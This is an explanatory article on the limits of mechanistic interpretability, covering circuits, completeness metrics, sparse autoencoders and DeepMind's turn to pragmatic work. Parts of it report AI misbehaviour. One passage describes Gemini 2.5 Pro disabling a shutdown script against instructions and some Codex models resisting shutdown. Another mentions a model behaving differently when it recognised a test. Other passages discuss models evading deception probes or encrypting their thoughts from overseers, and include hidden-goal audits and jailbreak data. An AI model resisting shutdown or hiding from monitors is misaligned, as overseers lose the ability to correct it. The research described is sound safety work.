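# How complete can mechanistic interpretability of neural network internals become?

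## What a full explanation of a neural network would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that cause it. Developers design a training process instead of writing those computations by hand. The process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and the network's method is encoded in those numbers without documentation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's job as translating such computations into algorithms that people can understand, and repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison to working out a program's source code from its compiled form.

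Researchers disagree about how much of a network they could ever explain, partly because they set different targets. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, want to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, which is informal program text written for human readers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a more practical test, which is whether someone knows enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Someone could pass that test for a particular purpose without being close to writing pseudocode for the whole network.

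### How a transformer produces a prediction

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list, often thousands of numbers long, is a running record at the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the records, each layer adding to their numbers.

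Attention heads and neurons add to the record. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one, all of them short lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the current position. A neuron works on one position at a time. It multiplies each number in the record by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern to the record, scaled by this activation. After the last layer, the network converts the record at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

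Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given text.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced one computation of this kind from end to end in a small model trained on Python code. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening mark of either type, and another activates positively on double marks and negatively on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the mark's type to the final position. The model then predicts the matching closing mark.

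The description is short because the OpenAI team trained the model to be readable. They forced almost all the weights to zero, roughly 999 in every 1,000 in their sparsest models, which left each neuron with only a few connections. Ordinary models have no such restriction. Anyone who has an ordinary model's weights can compute every activation for any text and write out the exact calculation as sums and products, but this would explain very little. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq points out that one can always describe a network in the units its architecture supplies, but anyone who tries to understand it through interactions among those units will not get far. Neurons in ordinary transformers tend to activate in patterns that match no human concept. A network may also use a method that no person would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned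 modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves, a strategy that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Because the raw units explain so little, researchers look for larger units or ways of dividing the network differently. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many activations that can be present more or less strongly. A standard example is a curve detector in an image model, which responds to pictures containing a curve. Bereska and Gavves define a feature more strictly, as a unit of representation that doesn't break down into simpler independent factors, and they allow that some features may not match any human concept.

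Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single one may respond to both cats and cars. A full interpretation therefore can't just label neurons and their connections, as it could if each neuron stood for one feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. This overlap would make neurons polysemantic and cause some interference between features, but the interference would stay small as long as few features are active together.

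A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its activation, and observing what changes. If ablating the neuron that records the type of quotation mark leaves the model unable to choose the right closing mark, the choice depended on that neuron. The result can also depend on the replacement value. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares setting the activation to zero, setting it to its average, and resampling, which means using the activation that the component had on some other input. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 5. It carries no information about the text, but setting it to zero could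 still disrupt every later component that relies on a value near 5. Redwood Research prefers resampling because it keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their link to the current input.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Gao and colleagues gave an ordinary model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then shifted the model's activations along the direction for quotation type, towards the values typical of a single mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect some property, such as whether the current token lies inside a quoted string. Unlike steering, it only observes the activations. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in them, but the network may not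 use it.

This vocabulary comes largely from work on image models, where researchers at first studied neurons one by one, much as neuroscientists had treated the single nerve cell as the unit of the brain. In 2017 Olah and colleagues found circuits in such models. They were trying to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, while most interpretability researchers at the time were trying to explain individual decisions. As language models improved, many of the researchers moved on to transformers and published mainly on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that academics in language processing accused these researchers of rediscovering established methods. In 2022 a team traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary,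 have been widely used since 2023, and by 2025 researchers were using related tools to trace circuits in commercial models.

### Four meanings of "complete"

People who ask whether an explanation is complete may have any of four things in mind.

One criterion for a full explanation is coverage of behaviour, or whether it accounts for everything the network does. Since nobody can list all possible texts, in practice this means everything the network does on a chosen set of inputs.

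A full explanation could also mean coverage of components, where every neuron, head and connection has a known role. A circuit can account for a behaviour and still fall well short of this. The four components at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the model uses only 9 of them to close a string. The other 32 presumably do something on other inputs.

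Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that faithfulness is well defined because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

The remaining sense is intelligibility, which means that a person can understand the explanation and use it. For example, Gao and colleagues found that one of their models computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Because this average shrinks as the text grows, they predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists correctly if the lists were long enough, and it did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes criteria for choosing among explanations that are already valid, mainly simplicity, fruitfulness and being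 hard to vary. Not everyone requires intelligibility, though. Redwood Research was partly interested in explanations that a computer could check and manipulate without any person understanding them.

An explanation can be easy to understand and predict a network's outputs on every test, yet be wrong about how the network produces them. Suppose a network with 200 neurons turns English nouns into plurals by finding the most similar noun from its training and copying that noun's ending. An analyst tests it on 5,000 common nouns and explains its behavior with these rules: add -s, add -es after s, x, ch or sh, and look up 60 irregular nouns in a list. A child could apply the rules, and they predict the network's answer for all 5,000 nouns, but the network doesn't contain them. For "box", it finds "fox" and produces "boxes", as the rules predict. For the made-up noun "gox", it finds "ox" and produces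 "goxen", while the rules predict "goxes".

The analyst's explanation covers the tested behaviour and is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful and assigns no role to any of the 200 neurons. A printout of all the weights is exact, includes every component and gives the right answer for "gox", but nobody can learn anything from reading it. A colleague might discover how 12 of the neurons turn "leaf" into "leaves". That account could be faithful and clear while covering only a few dozen nouns and leaving the other 188 neurons unexplained.

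### How researchers measure completeness

Researchers usually test an explanation by replacing part of the network with what the explanation predicts should be there and measuring how far performance falls. The research group EleutherAI tried replacing an entire layer of a language model with plain-language descriptions of features, but could not do so without dramatically degrading the model.

With circuits, the replacement consists of ablating everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the probability of the correct token:

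faithfulness score = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness score = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone, and, confusingly, 0 for completeness, the share that remains when the circuit is removed. Suppose the full model gives the correct token a probability of 0.90, and the fully ablated model gives it 0.10. If the circuit alone reaches 0.82, its faithfulness is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit still reaches 0.50, the completeness score is (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.5. The circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, but half the performance remains without it, so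 other parts of the network must be able to produce the same behaviour. For some prompts in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a small circuit reproduced the model's prediction, but ablating that circuit left much of the probability in place. Researchers also need to know that an arbitrary part of the network would not have done as well, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

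Both scores measure less than their names suggest, because they depend only on the model's final performance. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that a good result does not guarantee that the circuit reflects the internal computation. For example, the pluralising rules would pass a test of outputs on the 5,000 nouns.

Causal scrubbing goes further by testing what a hypothesis implies about the inside of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A records whether the first number exceeds 3, component B records whether the second does, and a later component checks whether at least one of them does. The third number and component C are supposed to be irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number exceeds 3 both times, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input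 can replace its activation on the other. B's activations can't be swapped, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing randomly among the swaps that the hypothesis permits and making them throughout the network in the same run. If the network still performs well, the test has not refuted the hypothesis. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they tend to score lower than vague ones.

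Redwood Research lists ways a wrong hypothesis can still pass. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot show which one a component represents. A hypothesis may also omit a component that only makes the right answer less likely on the tested inputs, which can inflate its score. A few months after publication, one of the team wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

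For language models, researchers often report "loss recovered". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Loss recovered places the model containing the explanation on a scale from a damaged baseline (0%) to the original model (100%):

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

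The choice of baseline can determine how good an explanation appears. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the correct token. Inserting the explanation raises the loss to 3.0 and lowers the probability to about 5%, a serious decline. The researchers' baseline is the same model with an entire layer's output set to zero, which has a loss of 12.0. This is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8. On this scale, the explanation recovers (12 − 3) ÷ (12 − 2), or 90%. A table of which word most often follows which, compiled by counting word pairs without examining the model, would recover 80% if its loss were 4.0.

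| What makes the prediction | Loss | Recovered, zeroed layer as baseline | Recovered, word-pair table as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Model with the explanation inserted | 3.0 | 90% | 50% |
| Word-pair table | 4.0 | 80% | 0% |

Bushnaq objects that nobody can interpret a loss-recovered figure without knowing the original loss and the baseline, which papers do not always report. Equal reductions in loss are also not equally hard to achieve, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 loses far more of a model's ability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq would rather ask how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as well as the one with the explanation inserted. Others in the same discussion agree but note that converting loss to computing power is difficult, because it requires accurate knowledge of how loss falls as training grows.

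## The case for aiming at full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Olah starts from the smallest pieces because he thinks people who start from the question that interests them are easily fooled. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the example of researchers who expect an image model that recognises dogs to contain a dog-head detector, and train a probe to find it. The probe may succeed in an early layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well. The researchers would then report a detector that the layer doesn't have. Tracing the connections can show whether the detector is there, since claims about a small enough circuit can be checked by mathematical reasoning.

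Olah wants circuits to support larger abstractions, and doesn't expect anyone to understand a large model circuit by circuit. Programmers similarly check claims about a program against its machine instructions, though they rarely think in those instructions. A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, so his hope of understanding one depends on the features being organised. Features often form families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and some language models appear to contain neurons for "token X in language Y". A family covering 1,000 tokens in 20 languages would have 20,000 members, but one rule would describe them all. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand through its structure. Many features also recur across different image models, so work on one network could help with the next. But most of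 his examples come from image models, and he acknowledges that superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

### Ruling out dangers by listing every feature

Olah would like researchers to be able to establish that a model will never lie, or that it will never manipulate its users. Testing can't establish this, because the claim also covers inputs that nobody has thought of. A million honest answers show only that lies are rare on the kinds of question tested.

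Elhage and colleagues proposed supporting such claims by listing every feature in the model (*Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). Researchers could then make claims about all of the features at once. They might also catch dangers they hadn't thought to look for, because an unfamiliar mechanism would still consist of features on the list.

Showing that a model has no feature for deception would be the simplest use of the list, but it isn't a realistic one. A model needs to represent deception to summarise a spy novel. Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler claim, that none of the features for deception takes part in certain circuits, which might be the ones that decide what the model tells its user. The argument needs four premises:

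- Features and their interactions account for everything important that the network computes.
- Researchers can find every feature and know that they have done so.
- They can tell what each feature represents and which circuits would be dangerous.
- The list remains valid on inputs unlike any that the researchers have studied.

Superposition threatens the second premise, because a list of neurons is not a list of features. Suppose that two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, as these pairs of activations:

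A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If an analyst finds A and removes everything along its direction to simplify the search for the others, B becomes (0, 0.87) and C becomes (0, −0.87), so they look like opposite ends of a single feature. An analyst who had all three directions, and knew that only one feature is active at a time, could read every activation correctly. The same approach can work for large numbers of features. In compressed sensing, recovering k active features out of n takes a number of neurons proportional to k × log(n/k). For 100 active features out of a million, that expression is about 920 using natural logarithms. A complete list of feature directions would therefore let researchers convert a network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition.

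Researchers could get a complete list of a model's features by training models without superposition, by recovering the feature directions from an ordinary model after training, or by combining the two. Elhage and colleagues thought all three approaches were possible in toy models and very difficult in large ones. A model without superposition would probably perform worse for its size, because many features are extremely rare. Some people's names appear less than once in a million tokens, and a neuron for each of them would be inactive nearly all the time. Recovering the directions after training, which is what sparse autoencoders attempt, doesn't affect the model's performance, but researchers don't know the true features, so they have nothing to check the list against.

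The first premise is also in doubt. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies it as an assumption behind the listing strategy, and argues that the strong version is probably false, though weaker versions are probably true. On the fourth premise, Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together in their toy models often don't interfere with one another, which suggests that a model might be easy to understand on a narrow range of inputs. But they warned that understanding a model only on such a range was unlikely to be enough for claims about safety.

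Olah's database comparison is of limited help here, because someone who knows how a customer database is organised but hasn't read it can't promise that it contains no false addresses. An AI could check the entries, and Olah accepts that interpretability may come to depend on automation. He would prefer an analysis that people can do themselves, partly because using AI to audit AI raises the question of whether to trust the auditor. He calls the idea of ruling out behaviours this way "vague, highly speculative".

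### Gao's case for ambition

Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the quotation-mark circuit, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) later reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, whose main focus had been full understanding, now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

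Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger. Without one, a programmer prints a few values, runs the program, guesses what went wrong and tries again. Each run gives a little information, and the picture that builds up can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at what it is doing, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's internals matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model, which pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, may give the same answers as an honest one.

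Understanding should also be more likely to carry over to future systems, which may differ greatly from today's. Gao likens much current practice to fixing broken software by switching settings until it works. A programmer who does this can't tell which later change will bring the fault back. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when a new kind of model will break it.

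Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress without first defining full understanding. Gao suggests two tests, causal scrubbing and replacing activations with values predicted from written descriptions of features. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers have devised, which Gao takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But a test that every method fails can't show which method is better, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

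Work since the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small shows how explanations might become more complete. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and left the neurons unexplained. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text. The earlier team had averaged over text from the task itself, which preserves the information that the task's prompts share. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer result because his team trained its own sparse models. He hopes that better metrics could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would show how to build an interpretable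 GPT-2.

Stricter tests create an incentive problem, since a more rigorous paper may report a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao wants the field to reward rigour for its own sake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) describes a similar pressure from practical benchmarks. Interpretability methods require extra effort, and researchers compare them with black-box methods that don't, so only projects that beat the benchmark survive, whether or not they improve understanding.

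### Why a signal may stop working

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that there is a limit to how useful the alternatives to full understanding can be, because many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Suppose developers have a probe that detects deception, and they penalise the model in training whenever the probe responds. The model can lower the penalty either by deceiving less or by representing deception in a form that the probe misses, and the training rewards both equally. Developers can slow this down by using the probe only to choose among finished models, which puts much less pressure on the signal than thousands of training steps would. The commenter thinks this delays the problem but does not remove the limit.

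The commenter argues that full understanding should have a higher ceiling because developers could find out why the model deceives and correct the cause. It may also be harder for the model to hide from. Another commenter thinks the danger is greater than the word "ceiling" suggests, since an AI might encrypt its thoughts so that overseers couldn't read them. A complete account of the network would at least have to include the mechanism that encrypts them.

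This argument for full understanding matters in practice only if researchers can achieve it in time. The first commenter thinks this is plausible. They call an agenda "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. They suspect that their main disagreement with people who want to abandon the goal is about whether it can be reached in time.

### How much a person can know

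The main objection in the replies to Gao is that full understanding may not be a coherent goal. It could mean that a person can answer any question about the model without delegating it to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no one can hold it all in their head. Just reading one-line descriptions of ten million features, at ten seconds each, would take more than three years without a break.

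A more modest version lets the person take as long as they like over each question and look up only the details that bear on it. The commenter replies that to be certain of an answer, the person still has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network overturns it. In the network that forms plurals, for example, an analyst may know exactly how 12 neurons turn "leaf" into "leaves", but can't conclude that the network never produces "leafs" without ruling out interference from the other 188 neurons.

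Checking every input can't replace understanding, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. The researcher Jason Gross argues on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that proofs about a network can be of reasonable length only if they draw on an understanding of how it works. If he is right, people who want guarantees about a network need to understand it, but this doesn't show that they can understand a large model well enough.

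The third stage of the objection addresses people who give up certainty and ask only for answers more reliable than practical methods can provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but when researchers ablate one component, others often compensate, which makes the ablated component look unimportant. Some attention heads also act against the answer that the rest of the network supports, and leaving them out can inflate a score, as with causal scrubbing. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call the goal ambitious if it only means getting better but fallible evidence.

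Some researchers think full understanding is achievable. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, argues that a formal definition of "explanation" would make finding one a well-posed and plausibly tractable search problem. A computer could then do some of the work that requires holding more in memory than a person can. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), answers the claim that faithful explanations must become uselessly complex by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This makes them far easier to experiment on, but it doesn't reduce how much there is to explain.

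The objection is strongest against the argument from listing features, which requires the kind of claim about the whole network that the commenter thinks no one can establish. Gao's argument requires less, because a programmer can use a debugger to find a fault without knowing the whole program, and an explanation can carry over to new systems without being complete. The commenter supports most of the research Gao describes, expecting it to produce new tools and to apply better to very different future systems, and objects mainly to promoting a goal that is probably impossible. Gibson also doubts that anyone will have a fully understandable model by 2028, but values the attempt. Sparse autoencoders rely on assumptions about how networks arrange their activations, and researchers who understood a small network rigorously could check those assumptions.

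### Understanding the principles of learning

People could also understand neural networks the way physicists understand gases, through laws that don't require tracking each molecule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and call it learning mechanics. It would explain how a network's architecture, data and training procedure together produce its final weights and performance. They say the theory should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

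Simon and colleagues' evidence includes simplified networks whose training has an exact mathematical solution, and scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Researchers can also work out some training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. None of this amounts to a theory of a large language model. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to take a long time, but reply to sceptics that theories of the separate building blocks are already useful.

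They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Theorists could work out when the assumptions behind interpretability hold, including the assumptions that features correspond to directions and that only a few features are active at once. The listing argument depends on both of these, and researchers now judge them mostly by looking at examples. A theory could also explain why particular circuits form, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

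Discoveries about circuits can help theorists in turn. Olah's example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. When these heads form during training, they can cause a visible bump in the otherwise smooth loss curve. The circuit explains this bump, which a law describing only the smooth curve would miss.

Learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees. It could therefore describe how a class of models usually develops without showing whether one of them contains a rare circuit for deceiving its users. Simon and colleagues also accept that the theory will be too low-level to explain meaning on its own, so anyone wanting to know what a particular model represents would still have to look inside it.

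## The case for working with partial understanding

Listing all of a model's features requires a tool that can find them. For several years the leading candidate was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were once to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models.

That team stopped aiming for full understanding partly because it was disappointed with SAEs. Anthropic's team also changed course, mainly because it had urgent uses for the partial understanding it could already achieve. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the field was studying networks at the wrong level from the beginning. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

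### Testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for indirect evidence, because there is no list of true features to check an SAE against. They reasoned that if SAEs were finding something real, they should help with a task that anyone can score without reference to interpretability.

The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants help causing harm. The standard tool is a linear probe, which uses all the activations at one point in the model. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

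Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They kept 1,014 similar prompts for validation. A further 3,850 came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

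The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on validation, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

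A second experiment showed that the SAEs were losing information. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations instead of on the activations. Validation scores hardly changed, but scores on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the ones trained further. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.951 means that the probe ranks roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 before.

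A commenter thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs, because a probe is trained on human labels to detect the human concept, whereas an SAE is supposed to find whatever concepts the model uses. The model might have its own version of "harmful intent" that agrees with the human one almost everywhere, and a safety researcher would want to know about the difference. The commenter would have preferred to test whether SAE features could predict something the model does, such as refusing. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't tell what went wrong. Their SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse than a probe. In both cases, the probe would be the better choice for catching harmful prompts.

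SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this difference, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also uncover such flaws. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall being repeatedly impressed by SAEs, until they built a stronger baseline and the improvement disappeared.

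Results on unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model, were mixed. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested it with biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Setting a biology feature to zero didn't work, but pushing it to negative values made the model fail some of the questions with little damage to other subjects. When they suppressed several features together, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, reported better results on a similar model by overriding features only under certain conditions. The earlier poor result may therefore have been partly due to how the features were changed.

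The DeepMind researchers say their probing result alone would not have changed their plans. They were more worried that so few people had found a task on which SAEs clearly outperformed other methods. They made SAE research a lower priority, but still use SAEs to explore data and models when they don't know what they are looking for.

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the results should matter most to people who had seen SAEs as a step towards listing every feature. Marks had never been convinced that exhaustive understanding would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind. Probes do well when researchers have labelled examples of exactly what they want to detect, and Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when they can't get such examples. In one of Marks's experiments, a classifier had to infer people's professions from their biographies, but profession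 was correlated with gender in its training data. Marks and colleagues found and removed features related to gender without using any examples that broke this correlation. Marks concedes that deleting words from the biographies also works well, which makes the experiment less persuasive. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack suitable examples if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpreting the model.

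### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

By December 2025, when Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced their team's new direction, their doubts had extended from SAEs to complete reverse engineering, which they called still "far out of reach". One reason was superposition, especially if features are spread over several layers. Another was that larger SAEs keep revealing concepts that smaller ones left in their error, so the error can't be dismissed as noise. Ablation gives ambiguous results because other components compensate for the one removed. Models also now write long chains of reasoning, call tools and respond to the results, so explaining how a model produces one token covers a tiny part of what it does. Models designed to be interpretable avoid some of these problems, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough to compete with the most capable models. Cammarata disputes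 at least one of these reasons, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition.

The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also help it perform. The team's successes have come from the legible part. For instance, researchers working with the team found SAE features that seem to indicate whether a model knows anything about a named person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The researchers didn't need to understand the rest of the network to do this. The team makes the same point about Anthropic's use of steering to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test.

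Some questions didn't require looking inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Others later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model. The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

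It now recommends choosing a goal that matters for future AI systems, then finding a task on current models that can stand in for it. For example, a researcher who wants to uncover hidden goals in future systems could train a current model to have one and ask colleagues to discover it. They should start with the quickest methods, such as prompting and probing, and develop a new one only if those fail. The stand-in task can also test understanding. If someone claims that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

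Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. In a milder joint statement, the team says that complete reverse engineering might work with enough time and investment, and that some people should keep trying. The team is advising on where one more researcher would do the most good.

### Stand-in tasks and basic science

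A stand-in task is useful only while success on it indicates progress on the real problem. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* supports the change of direction but warns that this link weakens as people optimise for the task, an instance of Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every model that lies strategically. They propose to keep looking for ways a task could mislead them, and to replace it when it does.

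This can be hard to notice from inside a project. In the best-known hidden-goal exercise, the investigators could search the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious. Some of their successes therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which the DeepMind team doubts would work on a real case. A commenter raises a similar worry about prefilling, in which a researcher writes the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling works well now, but a more capable model might recognise the trick, so the commenter suggests training current models to expect it and then comparing methods. Nanda prefers to study problems that have arisen in real models, because artificial ones may have peculiarities of their own.

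The SAE research is the team's main evidence that it needs such tasks. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but couldn't say what a better score meant. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later showed that reconstruction scores can mislead. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The practical tests exposed the weakness of SAEs sooner than better reconstruction scores would have, but they did not produce the better method for finding features that people who favour basic science hope for.

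Richard Ngo objects that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will have an impact tend to avoid the most important questions. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be used for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. Ngo distinguishes engineering, which tries to make models safer by whatever works, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, people will know a system is safe before they rely on it, whereas with engineering they may just have been lucky.

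Rohin Shah of DeepMind replies that most progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. Another participant points out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous. Ngo and Shah disagree about incremental safety work in general, not only interpretability. Ngo doubts that it reliably makes things better, while Shah expects it to reduce risk substantially overall.

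The DeepMind team partly agrees with Ngo. It accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected exploration, wants some of the field to pursue it, and says its own members disagree about how much to do. But it thinks researchers enjoy basic science and so already do more of it than its value justifies. It suggests exploring for about two weeks, then looking for a prediction or task that could confirm the findings, and moving on if there isn't one.

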